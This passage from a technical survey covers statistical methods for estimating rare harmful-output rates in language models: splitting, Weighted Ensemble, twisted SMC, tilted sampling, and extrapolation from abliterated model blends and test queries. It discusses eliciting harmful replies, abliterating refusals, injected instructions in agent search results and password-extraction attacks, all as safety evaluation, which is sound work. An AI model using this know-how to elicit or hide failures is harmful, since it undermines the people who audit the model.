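or about 21%. Repeated sampling with the same 5,000 draws would produce 0.05 failures on average, and would need about 2.2 million runs to match that error. The exact number of stages matters little. With 5,000 draws in total, two equal stages would give a relative error of about 50%, and ten would give 21% again.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which uses splitting to study failures in networks, notes that such a product is unbiased if the draws are independent. In practice they aren't, because the 1,000 draws at the second stage start from copies of the 100 outputs that passed the first, and copies of an unpromising output are all unpromising. This dependence makes the error larger than the formula gives, sometimes much larger.

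The investigator also needs a score that measures how close an output is to failure, and a threshold for each stage. A program can set the thresholds during the run, for example so that the top tenth of the outputs always pass. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, called adaptive multilevel splitting, and applies it to a model's activations. Adaptive splitting also makes small random changes to copies of finished samples, which would otherwise stay identical, and keeps a change only if the copy still passes the threshold. Copies of a partial reply don't need this step, because the model continues each one at random and they soon differ.

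*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts in this way. Its program turns lists of random numbers into prompts, measures how long or repetitive the model's replies are, and makes small changes to the numbers that produced the most extreme replies. The program needs only the text of the replies, and the team ran it on ten open-weight models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 replies per estimate. An estimate from 200 replies must be rough, since even two ideal stages of 100 draws, with a probability of 0.1 each, give a relative error of about 42%. The prompts are also artificial, so Eshra and colleagues offer the rates as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

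### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate in one fixed context with Weighted Ensemble, a form of splitting that chemists developed to simulate proteins. It gives every partial reply a weight, the share of the total probability that the reply stands for. The procedure is:

1. Start with $N$ empty replies, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the target model extend every reply by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
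3. Sort the partial replies into groups and add up the weights in each group.
4. Decide how many replies each group will have next, with at least one for every group and $N$ in total.
5. Fill each group's places by drawing from its current replies at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the replies drawn.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until one last extension completes the replies, then add up the weights of those that the judge marks as failures.

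Suppose an investigator runs 100 replies to the dog-poisoning request. At the first checkpoint, 98 have started to refuse and two begin with "Sure". The program gives each group 50 places, so the refusals now weigh 0.0196 each and the "Sure" replies 0.0004. By the second checkpoint, two of the 50 "Sure" replies have named a poison, while the other 48 suggest talking to the neighbour. The investigator now moves most of the effort away from the refusals:

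| Group | Replies before | Total weight | Replies after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50 | 0.98 | 20 | 0.049 |
| Harmless help | 48 | 0.0192 | 40 | 0.00048 |
| Names a poison | 2 | 0.0008 | 40 | 0.00002 |

If five of the last 40 replies end in working instructions and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.0001. With 100 ordinary runs, the smallest estimate above zero would be 0.01.

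The example also shows where the error comes from. All 40 replies in the last group descend from two replies, and those two descend from two earlier ones. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 replies starts with it. In that case, the estimate will be zero if every failure starts with "Sure". A failure by an unexpected route can instead make the estimate too high. If one of the 20 refusals turned into a short story that contained the instructions, it would add 0.049 to the estimate, making it nearly 500 times larger. The importance sampling example with stories had the same problem.

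Splitting has an advantage over a proposal model when an agent fails only after a search returns a page with a malicious instruction. A splitting program can copy the runs in which such a page appeared, without knowing how common these pages are. But each copy must include the state of everything outside the model, such as files, open pages and the simulated user, so the run can restart from that point.

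### Why the grouping doesn't bias the estimate

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of replies and any grouping. The proof uses $v(x_{\le t})$, the chance that a reply which begins with the tokens $x_{\le t}$ will end in a failure. Nobody knows its value, but the argument needs only that it exists. At each checkpoint, let

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, v(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a partial reply and $w_i$ its weight. This is the failure probability that the whole collection stands for.

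Extending the replies leaves $S$ unchanged on average. After ten more tokens, a partial reply with a 1% chance of failure may have a 5% chance or no chance, but the average over all the ways the model might continue is still 1%.

Redrawing the replies in a group doesn't change $S$ on average either. If group $b$ has a total weight of $W_b$ and receives $n_b$ places, each draw picks reply $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$ and gives it a weight of $W_b/n_b$. The group's expected contribution after $n_b$ draws is

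$$n_b \times \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\, v(x_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\, v(x_i)$$

which is what it was before. The number of places $n_b$ cancels, and the result holds for every way of forming the groups, provided that the rule uses only what the program has seen so far.

At the start, every reply is empty and $S$ equals the failure rate $Q(c)$. At the end, $v$ is 1 for failures and 0 for all other replies, so $S$ is the estimate. The estimate's average is therefore $Q(c)$.

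Because the estimate is unbiased and never negative, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching ten times the true rate. No similar bound applies to underestimates, and an unbiased method can return zero nearly every time.

The grouping does affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. Redrawing adds a variance of

$$\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\, V_b$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of $v$ among the replies in group $b$. If all the replies in a group have the same chance of failure, redrawing them adds no error, since it doesn't matter which ones the program drops. If the program instead put the 98 refusals and the two "Sure" replies into one group and drew 100 replies from it, it would lose both "Sure" replies 13% of the time. A grouping rule therefore doesn't have to predict the chance of failure, which would be very hard. It only has to put replies with similar chances together.

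### A comparison of groupings

Liu and colleagues tested several grouping rules on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The prompt described a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in the living room. They counted a continuation as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. Of 1,048,576 ordinary samples, about 13 were failures, a rate of 0.0000124. They then ran Weighted Ensemble 40 times with each rule, using 14,336 samples per run.

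The simplest rule groups partial stories by the classifier's score. Early in a story, this score gives little information about where the story is going, because it measures only how toxic the text already is. The model's activations may contain earlier signs, so the team also tried clustering stories with similar activations up to the eighth checkpoint and grouping by score after that. As a control, they grouped stories at random.

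| Grouping rule | Average estimate | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency (repeated sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000214 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Score throughout | 0.0000186 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 activations of the latest token, then score | 0.0000119 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| The same plus final-layer activations, then score | 0.0000125 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then score | 0.0000129 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

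(The percentages of zeros fit 34 runs better than 40.)

Efficiency is the number of samples repeated sampling would need for the same variance, divided by the number Weighted Ensemble used. Grouping by score alone was less than half as efficient as repeated sampling, even though 97.3% of its final stories were toxic. Most of those stories probably descended from a few early ones, so a high share of failures in the final sample doesn't show that the estimate is good. Random grouping did worst because it dropped stories regardless of how promising they were.

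The best rule roughly halved the number of samples needed, far short of the ideal example, where splitting was over 400 times as efficient as repeated sampling. The rule's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.00002, about 1.6 times the true rate, so a single run could easily be several times too high or too low. But the rule gave an estimate of zero in only 2.9% of runs, whereas repeated sampling with 14,336 stories would find no toxic story about 84% of the time.

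The efficiency of 2.16 may be somewhat too high, because the team also tried other layers and switching points and chose which ones to include in this comparison. The measured variance is uncertain, because it comes from 40 runs and the estimate is occasionally very large. The reference rate is also known only to within about 28%, so it is partly luck that the average estimate is only 4% away from it.

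Since the target model writes all the text, an investigator can reuse the samples if the definition of a failure changes. This helps after an incident, when people may revise what counts as harmful several times. In a test with a different prompt, the team lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and estimated the new rate from the old samples. Grouping with layer 4 activations gave 0.000285, compared with 0.000289 from ordinary sampling.

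### Learning a guide

Weighted Ensemble sorts partial replies with signals that already exist. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead train a set of twist functions, $\psi_t$, which give each partial reply a number meant to reflect how likely it is to end in a failure.

The program keeps $K$ partial replies and extends them one token at a time with a proposal model $q$, which may be the target model itself. After each token, it calculates

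$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})} \times \frac{\psi_t(x_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{<t})}$$

for each reply, with $\psi_0$ set to 1 and the final twist $\psi_T$ replaced by the judge's verdict $h(x; c)$. It then draws $K$ replies at random in proportion to these values, so a reply with a high value may get several copies and one with a low value may disappear. The estimate of the failure rate multiplies the average values from all the steps:

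$$\hat Q(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}$$

In the product for a single reply, every twist except the last appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the twists cancel and leave the judge's verdict. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the twists are poor, as long as no twist is zero for a partial reply that could still fail. For example, a twist that gave zero to every story would exclude stories from the estimate.

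The best possible twist is $v$, the chance of eventual failure from the proof above. Suppose the failure rate is 0.0001 and every failure starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.02. The chance of failure is then 0.0001/0.02, or 0.005, after "Sure" and zero after any other opening, so the program would continue only the "Sure" replies. The program can also use the twists when it picks tokens, by making each token's probability proportional to $p$ times $\psi_t$. Here it would choose "Sure" first every time. This version combines splitting with importance sampling, and with $v$ as the twist it becomes the ideal proposal.

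The rarity of failures makes good twists hard to learn, just as it makes the failure rate hard to measure. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained to recognise partial replies that lead to failure would have very few examples to learn from. Twists can instead be trained on a smoother signal, such as a toxicity score, but their quality then depends on how well that signal tracks the failure.

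Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also offers a way to check its own results. The failure rate is the normalising constant here, meaning the number that turns the probabilities of the failing texts into a distribution that adds up to one. Zhao and colleagues put limits on its logarithm. The lower limit follows from the shape of the logarithm. For any estimate that is right on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat Q(c)] \le \log Q(c)$$

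so the average of $\log \hat Q(c)$ over many runs tends to lie below the true value. The upper limit requires an exact sample from the distribution being studied, which here is a failure that the target model itself produced. The gap between the limits shows how far the program's samples may be from the target model's real failures.

This is valuable because a program's own samples can't reveal the failures it never produces. In the importance sampling example, a single real failure would have been a story nine times out of ten, and its large importance weight would have shown that the program's samples were missing stories. Someone investigating an incident may already have a real failure, the harmful reply itself. But it counts as an exact sample only if it came to light because it was a failure, not because it was an unusual or shocking one.

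Both limits hold only on average over runs. With a judge that gives 0 or 1, the lower limit is also useless whenever a run can return an estimate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A score that never reaches zero avoids this but changes the quantity the program estimates.

### Tilting the distribution

Dorman and colleagues don't divide the problem into thresholds at all. They define a series of distributions, each of which favours the rare property a little more than the last. If $s(x)$ is a score for output $x$, the tilted distribution is

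$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda s(x)}\, p(x \mid c)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. At $\lambda = 0$, this is the target model's own distribution. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an output that scores four points higher than another becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more likely relative to it.

No program can draw a text directly from the tilted distribution, because a text's score isn't known until the text is finished. The team uses transition path sampling, a technique from chemistry that builds a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each depends only on the one before:

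1. Generate a complete text with the target model and score it.
2. Cut the text at a random position and discard everything after the cut.
3. Let the target model write a new ending, and score the new text.
4. If $\lambda$ times the score has gone up, keep the new text. If it has gone down by an amount $d$, keep the new text with probability $e^{-d}$ and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Record the current text and return to step 2.

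After enough steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution. The program starts with a weak tilt and strengthens it gradually, so each chain begins with texts that already suit the next tilt.

A method called MBAR (multistate Bennett acceptance ratio) then combines the samples from all the tilts. It treats them as draws from one mixture and gives each text the importance weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\lambda_j s(x)} / Z(\lambda_j)}$$

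where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the samples that came from tilt $j$. The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are unknown, but each one is the average of $e^{\lambda_j s(x)}$ under the target model, which these same importance weights can estimate. The program solves all the equations together. For this to work, neighbouring tilts must produce some of the same texts, or nothing connects one part of the distribution to the next.

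### Results on children's stories

The team tested the method on TinyStories-8M with 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros. The two scores were the continuation's log-probability and its automated readability index, which estimates the age needed to read a text from its characters per word and words per sentence. A value of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six, and 14 to a university student. A very high value counts as unwanted behaviour for a model meant to write for young children.

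For each score, the experiment used ten tilts in each direction, with 400,000 samples per tilt, plus 200,000 ordinary samples. The baseline was repeated sampling that generated about as many tokens, roughly 400 million, in 4.2 million complete texts. Repeated sampling gave good estimates for typical values but found few or no texts at the extremes. The tilted samples covered both extremes, reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower, and gave much narrower relative error ranges there. On four other prompts, the method reached further than repeated sampling in nearly every case.

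For the most extreme values, only the order of magnitude of the estimates can be trusted. Halving the chain length changed some of these estimates by nearly 100%. Repeated sampling never reached these values, so there are no independent reference rates to check the estimates against.

The method also produces examples of the rare texts, which can be as useful as the rates. The continuations with the highest reading ages were repetitive. In one, a character's name ran on into "ru" repeated more than fifty times, which raised the index because it counts as a very long word. The model gave these texts a fairly high probability. An investigator who had seen only the rate might have concluded that the model sometimes writes sophisticated prose.

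Dorman and colleagues describe several cases where the method works badly. It can't tilt towards a yes-or-no verdict, because the chain needs a score that rises gradually. For unsafe replies, they suggest a stand-in score, such as a count of suspicious words. The judge can still decide which of the sampled texts are failures, but if the stand-in doesn't track harm, tilting towards it won't make harmful replies more common in the samples. A strong tilt can also trap a chain on one extreme text, because almost every change lowers the score.

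The beginning of a text rarely changes either. In a 200-token reply, only about one cut in 200 falls early enough to replace the first token. The new reply then loses everything that gave the old one its high score, so the program usually rejects it. In the paper's printed procedure, the cut always comes after the first generated token, so that token never changes within a chain. This is a serious drawback when a failure depends on whether the reply starts with "Sure". An investigator would have to allow cuts before the first token and run many chains from different openings. The team proposes letting chains with different tilts swap texts, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping its end.

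### Where the model's probabilities cancel

The procedure above uses scores but not the probability of any text, even though both the tilted distribution and the importance weights contain $p(x \mid c)$. To see why, let the kept part of a text be $k$, the old ending $a$ and the new ending $b$. The standard rule for a Markov chain of this kind, known as Metropolis-Hastings, accepts a change with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

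$$r = \frac{p_\lambda(k, b)}{p_\lambda(k, a)} \times \frac{P(\text{proposing } a)}{P(\text{proposing } b)}$$

The target model wrote the new ending, so it proposes $b$ with probability $p(b \mid c, k)$ and would propose $a$ with probability $p(a \mid c, k)$. Writing out the tilted distribution gives

$$r = \frac{p(k \mid c)\, p(b \mid c, k)\, e^{\lambda s(k,b)}}{p(k \mid c)\, p(a \mid c, k)\, e^{\lambda s(k,a)}} \times \frac{p(a \mid c, k)}{p(b \mid c, k)} = e^{\lambda [s(k,b) - s(k,a)]}$$

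All of the model's probabilities cancel. If the two texts differ in length, one factor remains, the old length divided by the new one, because the chance of cutting at a given position depends on the length.

The same thing happens in the importance weight. The mixture of tilted distributions is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = p(x \mid c) \sum_j \alpha_j\, \frac{e^{\lambda_j s(x)}}{Z(\lambda_j)}$$

and dividing $p(x \mid c)$ by it removes $p(x \mid c)$ and leaves the formula for $w(x)$ given earlier.

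An investigator therefore needs only a system that will continue a chosen opening and a way to score the finished text. Weighted Ensemble has the same requirements if it groups partial replies by score, since its weights depend on how many replies are in each group. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also doesn't need the model's probabilities if the target model writes the tokens and a separate program supplies the twists. In principle, all three could work through an API that lets a customer choose how the reply begins.

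Exact scoring has to reproduce the deployed system's temperature, truncation rule and rounding. The cancellation also makes this unnecessary if the deployed system itself generates the continuations, because every sample then reflects those settings and the estimate applies to the system as it runs.

Some of the most useful improvements give up this advantage. Weighted Ensemble was more efficient than repeated sampling on TinyStories-33M because it used activations, which requires access to the model's internals. Scores based on log-probability require access to the model's log-probabilities. If the new endings in transition path sampling come from a smaller model or a jailbroken prompt, the probabilities in the acceptance rule no longer cancel, so the investigator has to compute each ending's probability under both the target model and the model or prompt that produced it.

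## Extrapolating from cases where the failure is common

Repeated sampling, importance sampling and splitting all approach the true failure rate as the number of samples grows, though sometimes very slowly. In trend fitting, an investigator measures the failure where it is common, fits a line to the measurements and extends the line to where the failure is rare. More samples make the line more precise, but if the true relationship bends, the estimate converges to the wrong value. However, trend fitting gives an estimate even where other methods would find no failures.

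Researchers can extrapolate between models, from an unsafe version to the target, or across queries, from a small test set to a large deployment.

### Blending two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), call their method Logit Path Extrapolation. It needs the target model and a less safe variant. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and an "abliterated" copy that lacks the activation pattern behind refusals. At each token, the program runs both models and mixes their logits:

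$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The blend is the target model at $\alpha = 1$ and the unsafe model at $\alpha = 0$. The program draws every token from the blend.

Suppose the dog-poisoning reply can start only with "Sure" or a refusal, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.98 in the unsafe model and 0.02 in the target. Its probability is then 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.125 at $\alpha = 0.75$. The log-odds fall in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. For small probabilities the logarithm is almost equal to the log-odds, so it falls in a nearly straight line too, while near 1 it levels off. A harmful reply takes many tokens, though, and straight lines for single tokens don't guarantee one for the whole reply. Pernice and Aranguri found by experiment that the log of the failure rate was roughly straight when the rate wasn't close to 1. Their procedure is:

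1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and move towards the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each step, until at least half of the answers comply.
2. Move back towards the target with more runs at each step (between 13 and 100), and stop at the first step that produces no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate against $\alpha$.
4. Extend the line to $\alpha = 1$.

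If the failure rate is 30% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.6$, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, and extending the line gives 0.03% at the target, $\alpha = 1$. Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 2%, one fewer failure in 100 runs, the estimate would have been 0.009%.

The stopping rule also pushes estimates up. At a true rate of 0.5%, 100 runs contain no failure 61% of the time, in which case the program drops that step. If there is a failure, the measured rate is at least 1%, twice the true value. The low end of the line, which matters most for the extrapolation, therefore tends to be too high.

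### What "30 times fewer" measures

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. As a baseline, they ran Qwen 3 4B 100,000 times on each prompt, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They split the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 runs into two groups, according to whether it complied at least once in 100,000.

They then used AUROC to measure how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt from the group with failures gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the group without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of repeated sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs.

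AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The result therefore supports using the method to choose which prompts to examine further, but it is little evidence that an estimated rate of 1 in 50,000 is right. Repeated sampling is also a weak baseline on this measure, because a small number of runs finds no failures for most prompts in either group and so can't rank them.

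The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the abliterated model, without the mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep a proposal model close to its target.

Pernice and Aranguri note that the method needs a second model in which the failure is more common, and that the straight line below 50% compliance is an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings. For refusals, someone with the weights can often create the second model by abliterating a copy. A second model is harder to get for an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong files, because there may be no variant that does this often.

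### Checking the line against counted failures

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested how accurate such estimates are for Qwen3-8B and versions of it that they had fine-tuned to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, which a program can detect.

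The path uses the change that the extra training made to the model's log-probabilities. Fully reversing this change gives the original model, and going further in the same direction gives blends that fail often. $\alpha$ increases with distance from the safer model.

They also need only one set of judged outputs, where Pernice and Aranguri need several. The failure rate at $\alpha$ is the sum of $p_\alpha(y)$ over all the failing outputs $y$, so the slope of its logarithm is

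$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log P(\alpha) = \sum_{y \in F} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\; \frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(y)$$

where $F$ is the set of failing outputs. This is the average, over the failures, of how quickly each one's log-probability changes with $\alpha$. The program can calculate that from token probabilities it already has. If a fraction $\hat P_*$ of the outputs at the measured point $\alpha_*$ are failures, and their average slope is $\hat s$, the estimate at any other point $\beta$ is

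$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha_*)\, \hat s}$$

To choose $\alpha_*$, the program first generates outputs along the path without judging them. It measures how far each blend is from the original model and uses these distances to find a point before the failure rate starts to level off.

With 1,024 judged outputs per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate the team counted directly. The lowest counted rates were a few in 100,000. The team also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. The table shows each estimate as a multiple of the counted rate for four of the harder cases, in which the model had to write a whole function.

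| Task and training checkpoint | Counted rate | Straight line | Importance sampling | Share of the target's failures also found in the blend's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, later | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 502, later | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 329, earlier | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 400, later | 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

In the top row, the blend's sample contained none of the programs that made up the target's counted failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while the line's estimate was off by less than a third. This is good evidence that trend fitting can work where importance sampling fails. Importance sampling was more accurate than the line where the blend did produce the target's failures.

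The line may not work when the two models fail in different ways, as the second row shows. In the earlier example, the proposal model failed almost only through direct answers and the target mostly through stories. Suppose the rate of each kind of failure follows its own straight line between the two models. The total failure rate then falls steeply while direct answers are the more common failure and flattens out once stories are. An investigator with 100 runs per step would see only the steep part. Extending it to the target would give the target's rate of direct answers, which is a tenth of its true failure rate.

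A sum of several such lines can only bend in this direction, so a mixture of failures tends to make the estimate too low. Measuring too close to the point where nearly every output fails tends to make it too high, as Reichherzer and colleagues report.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested only targets with at least five counted failures, so we don't know how accurate the line is for probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code. The test was also not fully independent of the earlier work, since they thank Pernice and Aranguri for contributing to its early development.

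### From a small test set to the worst query

Jones and colleagues extend a line across queries. Given a test set of perhaps 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 or 100,000 queries of the same sort. They define $Q_p(n)$ as the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$P\big(p_{\text{elicit}}(x) \ge Q_p(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

To extrapolate it, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard shapes after rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They first turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Under the Gumbel assumption, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ with a score above $\psi$ satisfies, for high scores,

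$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with a negative slope $a$. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

$$-\log Q_p(n) \approx e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

In practice, the program calculates a score for every test query, fits the line to the ten highest and extends it.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the highest probability is 10⁻² among 10,000 queries, 0.1 among 100,000 and about 0.32 among a million. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

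The fitted curve also predicts the share of queries that will exceed a chosen threshold. Together with the test results, it gives the probability of at least one failure when $n$ queries are each run once, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$.

Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

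| Forecast | Typical error of the line | Typical error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

A factor of 47 is small compared with the range of the highest elicitation probabilities, which spanned tens of orders of magnitude. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Fitting the top of the distribution works better than extrapolating from its middle with a bell curve. Across all the set sizes, 34% of the first method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

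### One sentence in place of a failure rate

For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used their fixed-text proxy instead of a failure rate. They used one sentence per substance, such as one explaining how to make chlorine gas. To forecast the share of queries above a threshold, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

They also ran a smaller experiment in which they estimated failure rates by sampling. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries per case, drew 100 answers to each (or 500 if failures were very rare), and counted the answers that contained the key word. The highest rates often followed a roughly straight line here too. Forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the highest rate in the test set would stay the highest.

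This result is encouraging, but the task was easier. The forecasts covered one or two orders of magnitude instead of dozens, because a nonzero rate measured from 100 answers is at least 1%. A warning that names an ingredient would also count as a failure. The experiment shows that sampled rates can follow a similar trend, but not that a query with a high probability for the fixed sentence also has a high failure rate.

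### Forecasts for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates of the failure rate. Their queries were the 7,725 Grok-3 rewordings of 309 harmful requests.

Rewording alone moved the estimated rates by orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, while for one rewording it was 0.28, about two million times higher. The lower estimate is too small to check, but ordinary sampling also showed a large jump, both for Llama-3.1-8B and for other models. Between the original requests and the riskiest rewordings, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some rewordings softened the request as well. In one original, the user admitted to tricking a shop into a refund, while in the new version the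 user asked for help to "proceed legally".

To forecast risk on new queries, the team put a random 30% of the 7,725 into a test set and the other 70% into a simulated deployment. If $F(t)$ is the share of queries with a failure rate of at most $t$, the probability that the worst of $n$ independent queries exceeds $t$ is

$$1 - F(t)^n$$

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 queries will exceed it. The forecasts agreed well with the results for the simulated deployment.

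This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test. Angell and colleagues took $F$ directly from the test set and fitted no curve to its upper end, so the formula can't predict anything worse than the worst test query. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.13% of all queries could still exceed it, and at that rate a deployment of 5,400 queries would almost certainly include at least one.

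The random split also put rewordings of the same request on both sides. There is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests had at least one wording in the test set. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. Testing the method on new requests would require keeping all 25 wordings of each request on the same side.

### What would break the trend

Queries from real users are more varied than 100,000 queries from one generator. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the Gumbel forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by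 a factor of about 60.

They divide the error into parts, which may explain why their forecasts were too low while those of Jones and colleagues tended to be too high:

- **Chance variation in the highest scores.** With ten points and the usual way of plotting them, the forecast comes out too high on average, even if the true line is perfectly straight.
- **Curvature.** The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.
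- **A rare kind of query.** If the deployment contains a risky kind that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low.

More test queries reduce the effect of chance, and curvature is sometimes visible in the data. For example, an investigator who blends two models can fit the line to failure rates above 10%, then do 10,000 runs at a point where the line predicts a rate of 1 in 1,000. If about ten of those runs produce the failure, the line has held over two more orders of magnitude. But there could still be a threshold effect between that point and the target. Refusals might become almost certain only in the last few steps, which would put the true rate far below the line.

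A test set gives no sign of the kinds of queries it lacks. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not including the phrase, and the scores of the queries it does include may still fit a straight line perfectly. A service with a million queries a day would receive the phrase about once a day. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can recover the rare scores from the common ones. They propose training models to be easier to forecast, which may help developers before release but can't help someone investigate a model already in use.

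Forecasts can also go wrong when the users change. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same population, but note that attackers may adapt. In an experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When the test set contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that even if two populations are almost identical by standard statistical measures, their worst queries can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Comparing last month's queries with this month's therefore can't rule out a dangerous change.

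After an incident, an investigator has the query that caused it, which the test set may have lacked. The investigator can estimate that query's elicitation probability and compare it with the forecast for the number of queries the service had handled. If the forecast for a million queries was 0.001 and this query produces the failure half the time, the trend probably missed this kind of query.

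## Estimating how often unusual inputs trigger a given output

Trend fitting uses results on tested queries to predict failures on untested ones. An investigator who can specify the input distribution exactly can instead estimate what share of inputs triggers a given output, even if that share is one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined this problem and tested four methods on small models.

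### When all the chance is in the input

Wu and Hilton use greedy decoding, so an input always gives the same output, and the failure rate $Q(c)$ in any one context is either 0 or 1. Running the model again on the same context gives no new information. The randomness comes from the input $x$, which a program draws from a specified distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

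where $M(x)$ is the model's output and $C$ is a formal test that equals 1 for the behaviour of interest. Wu and Hilton call this low probability estimation. The result is a rate across inputs, but for a distribution that the investigator has written down, which may differ from what real users type.

They chose a very simple test, whether the next token is a given target token $t$. If $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$, the rate is

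$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \ne t\big]$$

For example, one could estimate how often a random string of English words makes "Sure" the model's most likely next token. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.02 after every string but never ranked first, this rate would be zero.

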